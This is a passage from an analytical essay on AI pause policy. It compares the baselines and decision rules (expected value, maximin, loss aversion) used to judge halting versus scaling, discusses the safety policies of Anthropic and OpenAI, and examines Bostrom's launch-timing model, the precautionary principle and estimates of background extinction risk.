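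Hardware improves too. According to Belrose, the computing power per dollar of graphics chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. Existing models would become more useful, because people could afford to let them try many answers and check their own work. Belrose also fears that if the pause ended suddenly, developers would use all the new hardware at once and capabilities would jump. Greg Colbourn replied that this assumes a pause with a fixed end, whereas serious proposals would keep it in place until there was a global consensus on how to build AI safely. His reply deals with the jump, but authorities would still have to hold back ever cheaper hardware until the world reached that consensus.

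The companies may not stay as they are under a halt either. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht argues that a ban on building data centres, as proposed in a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would crash the AI market. In a later exchange, reproduced in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he accepts that existing computers might keep today's models running, but doubts that the industry's finances and companies would survive. If he is right, a halt meant to leave current models in use could bankrupt some of the businesses that run them.

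Leicht also compares a pause to drawing a new situation at random. He thinks this would be unwise because the present situation is better than average, in part since several developers compete and democracies control the supply of chips. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* criticises the comparison because a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation. Leicht conceded that this was fair. What a pause would achieve depends on how governments and researchers used it, so neither a pause nor scaling would keep the situation as it is.

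A halt is therefore close to the present-state baseline. People can argue that it is worth the trouble, but it isn't inaction, because keeping AI at its present level would take continual work. Inspectors would have to track chips, and governments would have to restrict research and lower their limits whenever a new method got around them.

### Asking developers to prove safety

Another argument for a halt draws on other dangerous industries. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that developers in high-risk industries with well-established safety practices have to show that their activities are safe enough. *Shifting the burden of proof* compares AI to drug approval. Developers also know the most about their models and can run the best tests. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a company would have a reason to avoid finding out about it.

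As Huber's account of American law showed, governments treat some new products this way, but many old hazards never had to pass such a test. The demand is also hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what would prove that a much more capable system is safe, whereas a drug company knows what kind of trial would satisfy the regulator. If a government took the demand literally, no developer could meet it, and a rule written as a licensing requirement would amount to a ban.

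People could avoid this by dividing the burden of proof. Critics would first have to show that a certain kind of AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Each developer would then have to show that its own system was safe enough. With nuclear power, for example, a critic would have to explain why a reactor might release radiation, but wouldn't have to find the fault in a particular plant. Critics of AI may already have met their part, since even some heads of AI companies acknowledge a risk to civilisation. But the developers' part still needs a standard that a safe system could meet and an unsafe one would fail, and nobody has written one for superintelligence.

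### Momentum as a forecast and as a reason

Many people think, with some reason, that more capable AI is coming whatever anyone does, since companies and governments expect large rewards from it. Even if they are right, that does not make the outcome acceptable, just as a doctor can correctly predict that a patient will keep smoking without believing that he should.

The forecast also depends partly on people believing it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he is taking part in the race because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him. If every developer reasons like this, each continues because the others do. Any one developer may be right that its rivals would continue without it, but the developers can't jointly justify the race by saying it would happen anyway, because it would not happen if they all stopped.

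Momentum can still matter, because people have planned on AI continuing to improve. Their plans are a reason to give them notice or compensation, as with the owners of old power plants, but not a permanent right to continue.

Some advocates of a halt use momentum as a reason to stop early. They argue that governments can't halt AI at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because negotiating and setting up inspections takes time and companies will keep training models meanwhile. Scher and colleagues add that with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and become harder to find. Suppose it takes three years to bring a halt into force and developers are four years away from a model that could cause a catastrophe. Governments then have one year to start, although no existing model seems dangerous enough to justify a halt.

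An early halt might also make a later one easier, because the inspectors and agreements would already exist. But it could equally make people less willing to accept another. Many people came to resent Covid-19 restrictions, and a government that proposed them again might get less support than in 2020. The effect probably depends on whether people think the first halt was worthwhile.

### One laboratory, one country and the world

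A company and a group of governments use different baselines, so they reach different answers about how much risk a training run adds.

Let R(N) be the risk when every company in a group N continues. Company i finds its own added risk by comparing this with the risk when everyone except i continues:

R(N) − R(N without i)

A global authority would compare it with the risk when nobody continues:

R(N) − R(nobody)

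Suppose there are five similar companies, and the danger comes from whichever builds superintelligence first. To use invented figures, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if all five continue. If one stops, the risk only falls to 9.5%, because the other four will get there almost as soon. If all five stop, it is zero. Each company can truthfully claim that it adds only half a percentage point, but those five claims add up to only 2.5 of the 10 points that the companies cause together.

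The result changes if the companies could cause separate catastrophes. If each of the five has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its own system, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops. Each company therefore adds about 1.8 percentage points, and the five contributions sum to 9.2 points, nearly the whole risk. So when a company takes its rivals' conduct as given, its own contribution is small only to the extent that a rival would otherwise cause the same disaster.

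A company might even calculate that its own scaling could reduce the total risk, because it is more careful than its rivals and stopping would let a reckless one take the lead. This can be true of some companies, but they can't all be more careful than average. Outsiders have good reason to distrust the claim when the company making it would also profit from continuing.

The same applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. LawAI likewise expects AI progress to continue if only Silicon Valley stops. An American official could therefore consistently think that a national pause would achieve little and that a global halt would prevent most of the danger, because the two judgments use different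 baselines.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic changed its own default in this way in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in 2023. The default was then to stop, because Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the policy's next level.

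Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly on the grounds that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. It argued that if it slowed down to build safeguards and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. The policy accordingly begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic kept both in version 3.4, issued in July. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was massive, and complained that the company could have said from the start that its commitment depended on others.

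Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals will carry on anyway and are less careful. But a company that had simply found its promise too expensive to keep would probably give the same reasoning. The two explanations lead to different behaviour if the rivals agree to stop. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did the same. That fits its stated reason, but nobody can test whether it would follow through until the others make such an offer.

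Some other developers also measure risk partly by comparison with their competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this at several of the twelve companies it assessed and warned that it could let standards weaken across the industry. The paper scored the companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, then on an earlier version of its policy, had the highest score at 34%, and the median was 18%.

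In a hypothetical case, two companies each promise never to release a model more than 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. One releases a model at that limit, which raises the limit for the other, and they keep taking turns. After ten releases, the newest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, and neither company has broken its promise. A limit fixed at 10% above the original would have blocked the second release.

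Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the policies used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most of the policies also let the companies decide whether to take important steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. A company with a policy like this can stop if it wants to, but an outsider can't tell in advance what would make it stop.

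### OpenAI's pauses and who has to justify resuming

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, with a different default each time. In August it stopped some of its training for a set period. When such a period ends, training restarts unless people who are still worried make the case for extending the pause. In September it stopped again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so training would stay off until someone made the case for resuming it.

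Suppose that after two weeks OpenAI's engineers still didn't know whether their safeguards would hold. Under the August arrangement they would resume training if the time was up, while under the September one they would wait, even though the evidence and the danger would be the same. But in September OpenAI still judged its own confidence, and a company that is losing money by waiting may become confident too easily.

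OpenAI then proposed making safety cases a condition for frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual forms, in which a developer argues that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. People outside the company can check a written argument for mistakes much more easily than they can check a developer's unexplained confidence. But a lenient assessor would weaken the requirement. The evidence is also weaker before a run, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models.

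Others who called for a slower pace in 2026 placed the burden of proof differently. Amodei's checkpoints would leave scaling as the default below a set level of capability. The AI Futures Project's opening pause would make stopping the default from the start, and training would never resume if officials never finished the rules for resuming it. The proposed ten-year stop on making frontier training chips would require no evidence from anyone while it lasted. Scher and colleagues would wait until the field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) had a years-long record of success and there was established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence.

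The six-week minimum on Anthropic's November delay guarantees some time for safety work, but the delay has no stated conditions that must be met before training begins.

A company can voluntarily take on the burden of proof, as OpenAI did in September, but its rivals can keep training while it waits. Anthropic gave this disadvantage as its reason for changing its policy. Governments could remove that disadvantage by applying the same condition to every frontier developer. Some companies would then have to stop against their will, and governments would owe them the justification that Matthew Barnett asked for.

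## Which decision rules depend on the baseline

People who disagree about the default can still agree on what to do if their decision rule compares the options directly. Other rules require a stronger justification for departing from the default than for staying with it, so the choice of default can determine which option is chosen.

### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while transition risk arises once, when the world moves to another condition. In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the background risk is the untreated patient's daily chance of a fatal heart attack, and the transition risk is the chance of dying on the operating table.

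During a halt, the world would still face background risk, including any risk from enforcing the halt. Building superintelligence carries a transition risk, but success might lower the background risk afterwards.

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that a halt lasts 50 years, with a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If developers continue instead, they soon build superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. If people survive that, the risk for the next 50 years is 0.05% a year. The total risks are:

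Halting: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Continuing: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 12.2%

Halting is 2.7 percentage points safer than continuing, whichever option is the baseline. The baseline only determines whether people describe the difference as risk that continuing adds to a halt or as risk that halting removes from continuing.

The ranking is sensitive to small changes in background risk, though. Continuing becomes safer if the background risk during the halt is above about 0.26% a year, and actual estimates are much too rough to distinguish 0.2% from 0.26%.

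With the same yearly figures, continuing is safer if the halt would last longer than about 70 years, because the transition risk comes only once while the extra background risk keeps accumulating. A halt may also just postpone the transition. If the world builds superintelligence at the end of the 50 years, halting is safer only if research in the meantime has cut the transition risk from 10% to below about 3%.

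### Six rules applied to the same figures

The table shows what someone would do under six decision rules, given these figures. For the fourth rule, suppose the person is 60% confident that halting is better.

| Rule | If halting is the default | If scaling is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lower total risk | Halt | Halt |
| Add no more than one point of risk to the default | Halt | Free to keep scaling |
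| Count losses double | Halt | Keep scaling |
| Depart from the default only with 75% confidence | Halt | Keep scaling |
| Choose the option with the best worst case (maximin) | Tie | Tie |
| Choose the option with the smallest possible regret (minimax regret) | Tie | Tie |

Comparing total risks leads to the same choice from either baseline because the baseline cancels out. The same is true of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let V(H) be the expected value of halting, V(S) the expected value of scaling, and B the value of any baseline. Then

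V(H) − B > V(S) − B

exactly when V(H) > V(S).

This comparison works only if people use the same baseline for both options. A supporter of a halt who thinks of halting as "no change" might put its risk at zero and compare that with 12.2% for continuing. A supporter of scaling could make the opposite mistake, putting the risk of continuing at zero and comparing that with 9.5% for halting. Bostrom objects to the first mistake when he denies that the world without superintelligence is a risk-free baseline.

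A regulator might instead limit how much risk a decision can add. Suppose the limit is one point. If halting is the baseline, continuing adds 2.7 points, so the limit forbids it. If continuing is the baseline, it adds no risk and halting reduces risk, so the limit allows either.

The same limit can keep a halt in place after it has become the more dangerous option. At a background risk of 0.3% a year, halting would carry a total risk of 13.9%, 1.7 percentage points more than continuing. A regulator that uses halting as the baseline would still allow it. A limit on total risk avoids this problem. With the original figures, a limit of 10% over 50 years would allow halting and rule out continuing, whatever the default. But a limit of 5% would rule out both, which is the deadlock in the symmetry objection.

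Many people are loss averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose someone counts losses double. Compared with halting, continuing to scale adds 10 points of transition risk but removes about 7.3 points of background risk. If halting is the default, the added risk is a loss that counts as 20 points, so the 7.3-point gain doesn't justify scaling. If scaling is the default, halting gives up 7.3 points of protection, a loss that counts as 14.6. This is more than the 10 points gained by avoiding transition risk, so the person keeps scaling.

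If losses count double, the default option ranks higher whenever neither side's stakes are more than twice the other's. In this example, that happens when the background risk is between about 0.15% and 0.5% a year.

This result depends on counting the AI risk and the background risk separately. Someone who added them together first would see a single change of 2.7 points. Doubling that change when it is a loss wouldn't alter its sign, so the person would choose to halt from either default. Adding the risks together seems reasonable here because everyone dies in both kinds of catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the cause should matter so much.

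A demand for confidence has a similar effect. Suppose someone will depart from the default only if they are at least 75% confident that the alternative is better. If they are 60% confident in halting, and so 40% confident in scaling, they will keep whichever one is the default. They would switch from scaling to halting only if their confidence in halting reached 75%, and from halting to scaling only if it fell to 25%. Barnett and Scher's demand for "justified confidence" works this way, with halting as the default.

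Demanding high confidence before departing from the default makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon, or if departing would be harder to undo than staying. Without such a reason, the demand is hard to defend. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, someone who keeps scaling while 60% confident that halting is better is choosing the option they think is probably worse.

### Rules that ignore probabilities

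Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, however unlikely that case is. Both options in the example could end in extinction, so maximin favours neither. To defend a halt with maximin, people would have to show that a halt could not end in extinction, or that a failed launch could be worse than extinction. One of Bostrom's critics fears a worse outcome, in which powerful people use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. But enforcing a halt might also end in lasting tyranny.

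Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available option would have in the same circumstances. If halting ends in extinction when continuing would have succeeded, the regret is the loss of everyone's life. Continuing carries the same regret in the opposite case, so the two options tie again, and neither rule depends on which option is treated as the default.

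Maximin and minimax regret can both distinguish between halting and continuing if people apply them to ranges of total risk. Suppose the background risk during a halt could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5% a year, and the transition risk anywhere from 12% to 18%. The total risk is then 2.5% to 22.2% for halting and 14.2% to 20% for continuing. People using maximin would continue, because the worst case is 20% for continuing and 22.2% for halting. People using minimax regret would halt, because halting could be at most 8 percentage points riskier than continuing, while continuing could be almost 18 points riskier than halting.

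So people can agree to ignore the default and still disagree about what to do. They also need to justify the upper and lower bounds on each option's total risk. If nobody can rule out any value from 0 to 100% for either option, the two options are tied again.

### A model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom uses expected value, so changing the baseline alone cannot overturn his results. They do depend on his comparator, which is what he thinks would happen without superintelligence. In that scenario, everyone now alive still dies, after an average of 40 more years. He gets the 40 years from a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30.

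He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

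(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97%.

The threshold is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom's general condition also takes account of quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%.

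The 97% threshold also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate, Bostrom's medium case, the threshold falls to about 44%.

Launching immediately and never launching are not the only choices, because people could wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. But people also die during the wait, at a rate of about 2.5% a year in the model. If the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that maximises average life expectancy is

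t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year (r ≈ 0.105). The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 points, but 2.5% of people would die before the launch, most of whom would have lived to benefit from it if it had not been delayed. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

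Very fast and very slow research both shorten the wait. If research halves a 50% risk every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years because the risk soon becomes low. If research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, so the best choice is to launch immediately. Long waits are best when the initial risk is extremely high and research is slow but still useful. At an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years, apparently a misprint.)

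In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up once developers had the finished system to study. The best plan is then usually to finish the system and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In one version, the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause is about nine months, and if it is 80%, just over two years. In another version, which adds safety tests, developers do better without a fixed date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

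Bostrom summarises his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Halting training now would delay the finished system he wants researchers to study, so his models support a late pause much more strongly than an early one. He adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire.

### What the results depend on

The 97% threshold is so high partly because the baseline is only 40 more years of life. A fatal launch would take those 40 years from each person, while a successful one would add 1,360. If ordinary medicine could extend the baseline to 100 years, the threshold would fall only to 93%. At 700 years, it would be 50%. If people could live another 1,400 years without superintelligence, no risk would be worth taking for a longer life.

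Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, after research had made it much safer, because most people now alive could still expect to see it.

The comparator also makes minimax regret favour launching even at a 99.9% risk of death, because someone who refuses to launch might miss 1,360 years of life, while someone who launches can lose only 40. This odd result is a good reason not to use minimax regret when probabilities are available.

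The threshold also depends on Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. On this view, the extinction of humanity is bad because it kills about 8 billion people, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose that for each person alive today, humanity's survival would also mean 10,000 years of life for people not yet born, with or without superintelligence. The condition for launching becomes

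(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

The threshold drops from 97% to about 12%, even though, without superintelligence, everyone now alive still dies after 40 years. The 10,000-year figure is invented. Counting future people does not always favour waiting, because the threshold would rise again if superintelligence made their lives much longer or better.

The waits are also short because the calculation counts only existing people, 2.5% of whom die each year. New generations replace them, so these deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom describes an earlier model that weighs background risk to humanity against transition risk. In that model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly background risk.

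Suppose, using the invented figures from the first example, that the transition risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the background risk is 0.2% a year, and a successful launch ends the background risk. Developers should launch immediately if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, but should wait about 16 years, until the transition risk is below 2%, if the aim is only for humanity to survive.

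Bostrom's point that the world is already dangerous still holds when we count future generations, because humanity as a whole also faces background risk. But there is much less reason to hurry in this example, because in a given year the chance of extinction is less than a tenth of an individual's chance of dying.

### Objections and replies

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and ignoring what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should not build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

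In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the calculation leaves out preferences such as wanting the world not to end. He thought the surgery comparison assumed that a social planner would decide on the operation and ignore the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs could inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's point about consent, because nobody can opt out of a global launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

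Bostrom also said he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter as the correct view overall. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it could be part of a more complex moral view. Haggstrom expected this answer and worries that it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers treat them as advice.

Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they aim to benefit their living citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but people can care about future generations without caring about them as much as they care about the living.

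Even a modest concern for future generations delays the launch considerably in the model. One commenter changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, this change moves the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's short waits are therefore best only for people who would not make even this sacrifice.

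A critic also objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far. The critic is right that the omission matters, since the baseline greatly affects the threshold.

Bostrom denies that his model makes a 97% risk "acceptable". He says it shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below that level. The model leaves out much else, including how the benefits are distributed and whether people value each extra year less as their lives get longer. The confusion is understandable, because the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

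He was replying to a commenter who pointed out that the simple model treats two plans as equally good. One carries a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, someone kills 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, and the commenter thought the first was even worse because humanity might not survive it.

Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He also noted that the second plan would leave people with very unequal lives. His model doesn't depend on the default, but his first point does, because he treats continued development as something people merely allow. Someone who sees each training run as a new act would reply that developers are imposing the risk on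 everyone else.

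## The symmetry objection, premise by premise

The symmetry objection, which turns the argument from missing numbers against a halt, has three premises:

1. An act that creates an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe is intolerable.
2. Halting AI creates such a risk.
3. Nothing relevant separates halting from continuing.

If all three premises are true, the rule in premise 1 forbids halting as firmly as it forbids continuing. The world has to do one or the other, so the rule is useless.

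People who raise the objection can adopt premise 1 from their opponents to show what follows from it, without believing it themselves. An advocate of a halt can avoid the objection by giving up premise 1, but then needs a different argument, such as Scher and colleagues' argument from a 10% chance of extinction. The objection could therefore defeat the argument from missing numbers without affecting the rest of the case for a halt.

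The word "creates" also depends on an unstated baseline. If people count only the risk an option adds to the default, premise 1 always permits the default, just as a limit on added risk would. It forbids both options only if people count all the risk that each one carries.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

The objection comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should be "better safe than sorry". Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts weak versions of it, such as the Rio Declaration's statement in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive.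 In the 1990s, a conference on Europe's seas declared something close to premise 1, that a small doubt about safety is enough to justify stopping an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation carries risks as well. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal. The more common complaint is that the strong version costs too much.

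One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from 5 to 112. The head of the EPA worried that the expense would close some water companies and leave people digging private wells with far more arsenic in them. Some research also suggests that heavy spending on regulation causes deaths, and one estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent. At that rate, the new limit would cause about 28 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't vouch for the figure, and other researchers dispute it. But the strong principle applies to any plausible danger, so it forbids the new limit as well as the old one.

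The legal scholar Frank Cross had already criticised the principle in 1996, in *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle*. Cross argued that the principle leads people in harmful directions. Sunstein found much of the article convincing, but he thinks the principle gives people no direction. A critic who opposes an AI halt on Cross's grounds has to show that a halt would do more harm than good. The symmetry objection follows Sunstein and needs only a plausible catastrophe that a halt might cause.

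Many people nevertheless believe that the principle offers guidance. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks. They take the status quo as their baseline, notice what they might lose from a new activity, and overlook what they would gain. He attributes this mainly to loss aversion, but also to a belief that nature is benign and a tendency to forget the side effects of regulation. Someone who takes today's food supply as the baseline may worry about the unknown dangers of genetically modified crops without thinking of the people who would be healthier if nutritious food were cheaper.

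In the dispute over AI, this can happen on both sides. Someone whose baseline is the present world notices the danger of the next model and overlooks the deaths that AI might prevent. Someone whose baseline is continued progress notices the inspectors and the lost cures, and treats the danger of AI as part of the background. Both can sincerely believe that they are being cautious. Sunstein's explanation shows how people get a verdict from a rule that doesn't give one, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong, because someone who overlooks the risks on one side may still be right about which side's risks are larger.

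Sunstein also considers the defence that the principle is maximin, applied when nobody knows the probabilities. He replies that people who mean this should say so, and that following the rule would mean spending too much of a limited budget on the hazards people understand least. He adds that research often turns an unknown probability into a known one, so gathering information can be better than responding to the worst case. For AI, this point does not clearly favour halting or continuing. A halt would give safety researchers more time, but Hanson thinks people learn about AI mostly by using it.

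### Premise 1: whether missing numbers are a reason to stop

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that radical uncertainty favours going ahead. He says that nobody had much idea what would follow from the printing press or fossil fuels when they were new, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about the danger. He thinks people become more pessimistic as they keep arguing, because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would hold together.

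The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, but it would be absurd to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three. The first is that a hundred major inventions have not killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests the opposite. He adds that Cowen gives no reason to prefer one record to the other. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but people can make that figure as small as they like by inventing more outcomes. The third treats any unproven claim as false. Alexander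 recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small. His advice to assign a probability of 50% in cases of total ignorance has a problem similar to the one he finds in counting outcomes. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, survival under tyranny and survival in freedom, extinction seems to get a third. But he doesn't rely on this advice for AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about the arguments, and asks Cowen to do the same.

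This reply doesn't depend on the baseline, because it concerns what people can infer from not knowing. It also applies to a halt, since being unable to predict how policing the world's computers would go doesn't show that it would be harmless. If Cowen's agnosticism makes extinction by AI a distant possibility, it does the same for worldwide tyranny under a halt. His agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with his expectation that the good AI does will considerably outweigh the bad.

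Cowen has a second argument, which Alexander's reply doesn't address. Most Americans alive today have lived only with American dominance and without truly radical technological change, and Cowen thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. If so, "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table", and people should ask what they will get in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI at least offers great benefits, including help with other threats to humanity.

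This argument works against people who take the present state as their baseline and assume that a halt would preserve it. But it doesn't show that every kind of upheaval is equally dangerous. A passenger whose flight will be rough on any route still has a reason to avoid a thunderstorm. If the baseline is the present course, it already includes the upheaval Cowen expects, so his point gives no further reason to continue. People then have to compare an unstable world that is building superintelligence with one that isn't.

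### What counts as one act

Premise 1 condemns "an act", but people can divide AI development into acts in different ways. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that how they do so affects what precaution requires. Drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, she points out that each decision to develop a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk, while the decisions together add a lot.

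Suppose that a regulator tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe and that each training run carries a risk of 0.2%. Every run passes. But a hundred such runs have a combined risk of

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

When nobody has figures for the risk, the same problem arises in a vaguer form, because one more run never seems to turn a tolerable danger into an intolerable one.

Vredenburgh concludes that the precautionary principle would probably require a decision-maker to go ahead with any single system, since the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny. But it would probably recommend caution if applied to the whole series. The principle itself doesn't determine which way to apply it. She doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

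If she is right, the rule in premise 1 may never forbid continuing, because no single run is bad enough. But people can divide a halt in the same way. Suppose governments renew it every year and each year of enforcement carries a 0.2% risk. Every renewal passes the regulator's test too, although a century of them carries the same 18% risk as the hundred training runs. It is unfair to judge either AI or the halt in pieces and the other as a whole, because only the one judged as a whole will seem intolerable.

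The choice is partly one of baseline. When people judge a run on its own, they compare it with the world after the previous run, so the baseline becomes more dangerous each time. The same thing happened in the example of two companies that each measured a new model against the most dangerous one already released. Comparing one whole course of action with the other removes both the moving baseline and the apparent safety of small steps.

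### Premise 2: the dangers a halt would leave in place

Some of the dangers of a halted world exist already. The natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are not unquantifiable, because people can put a limit on them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

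e^(−μt)

Humanity would have been very unlikely to survive for 200,000 years if the yearly risk of extinction were high. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and by the same reasoning the yearly risk is likely to be below 1 in 870,000.

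This method could mislead, because nobody would be here to apply it if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by modelling how long a species might take to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias would be severe only if that ability took nearly 200,000 years to develop and had almost no chance of arriving sooner, which they consider implausible. The limits also fit the rates at which other mammals have died out.

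On these figures, the natural risk of extinction during a 50-year halt is almost certainly below 0.4% and probably below 0.06%.

No such limit exists for nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and with t at 81 years the same formula gives almost no reassurance. Even if the yearly risk of extinction had been 2.8%, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. A yearly risk of 2% would mean about a 64% chance of extinction over a 50-year halt. Few people think the risk is that high, but the record is too short to rule it out, so they have to argue for a lower figure on other grounds.

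President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, since there is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate it.

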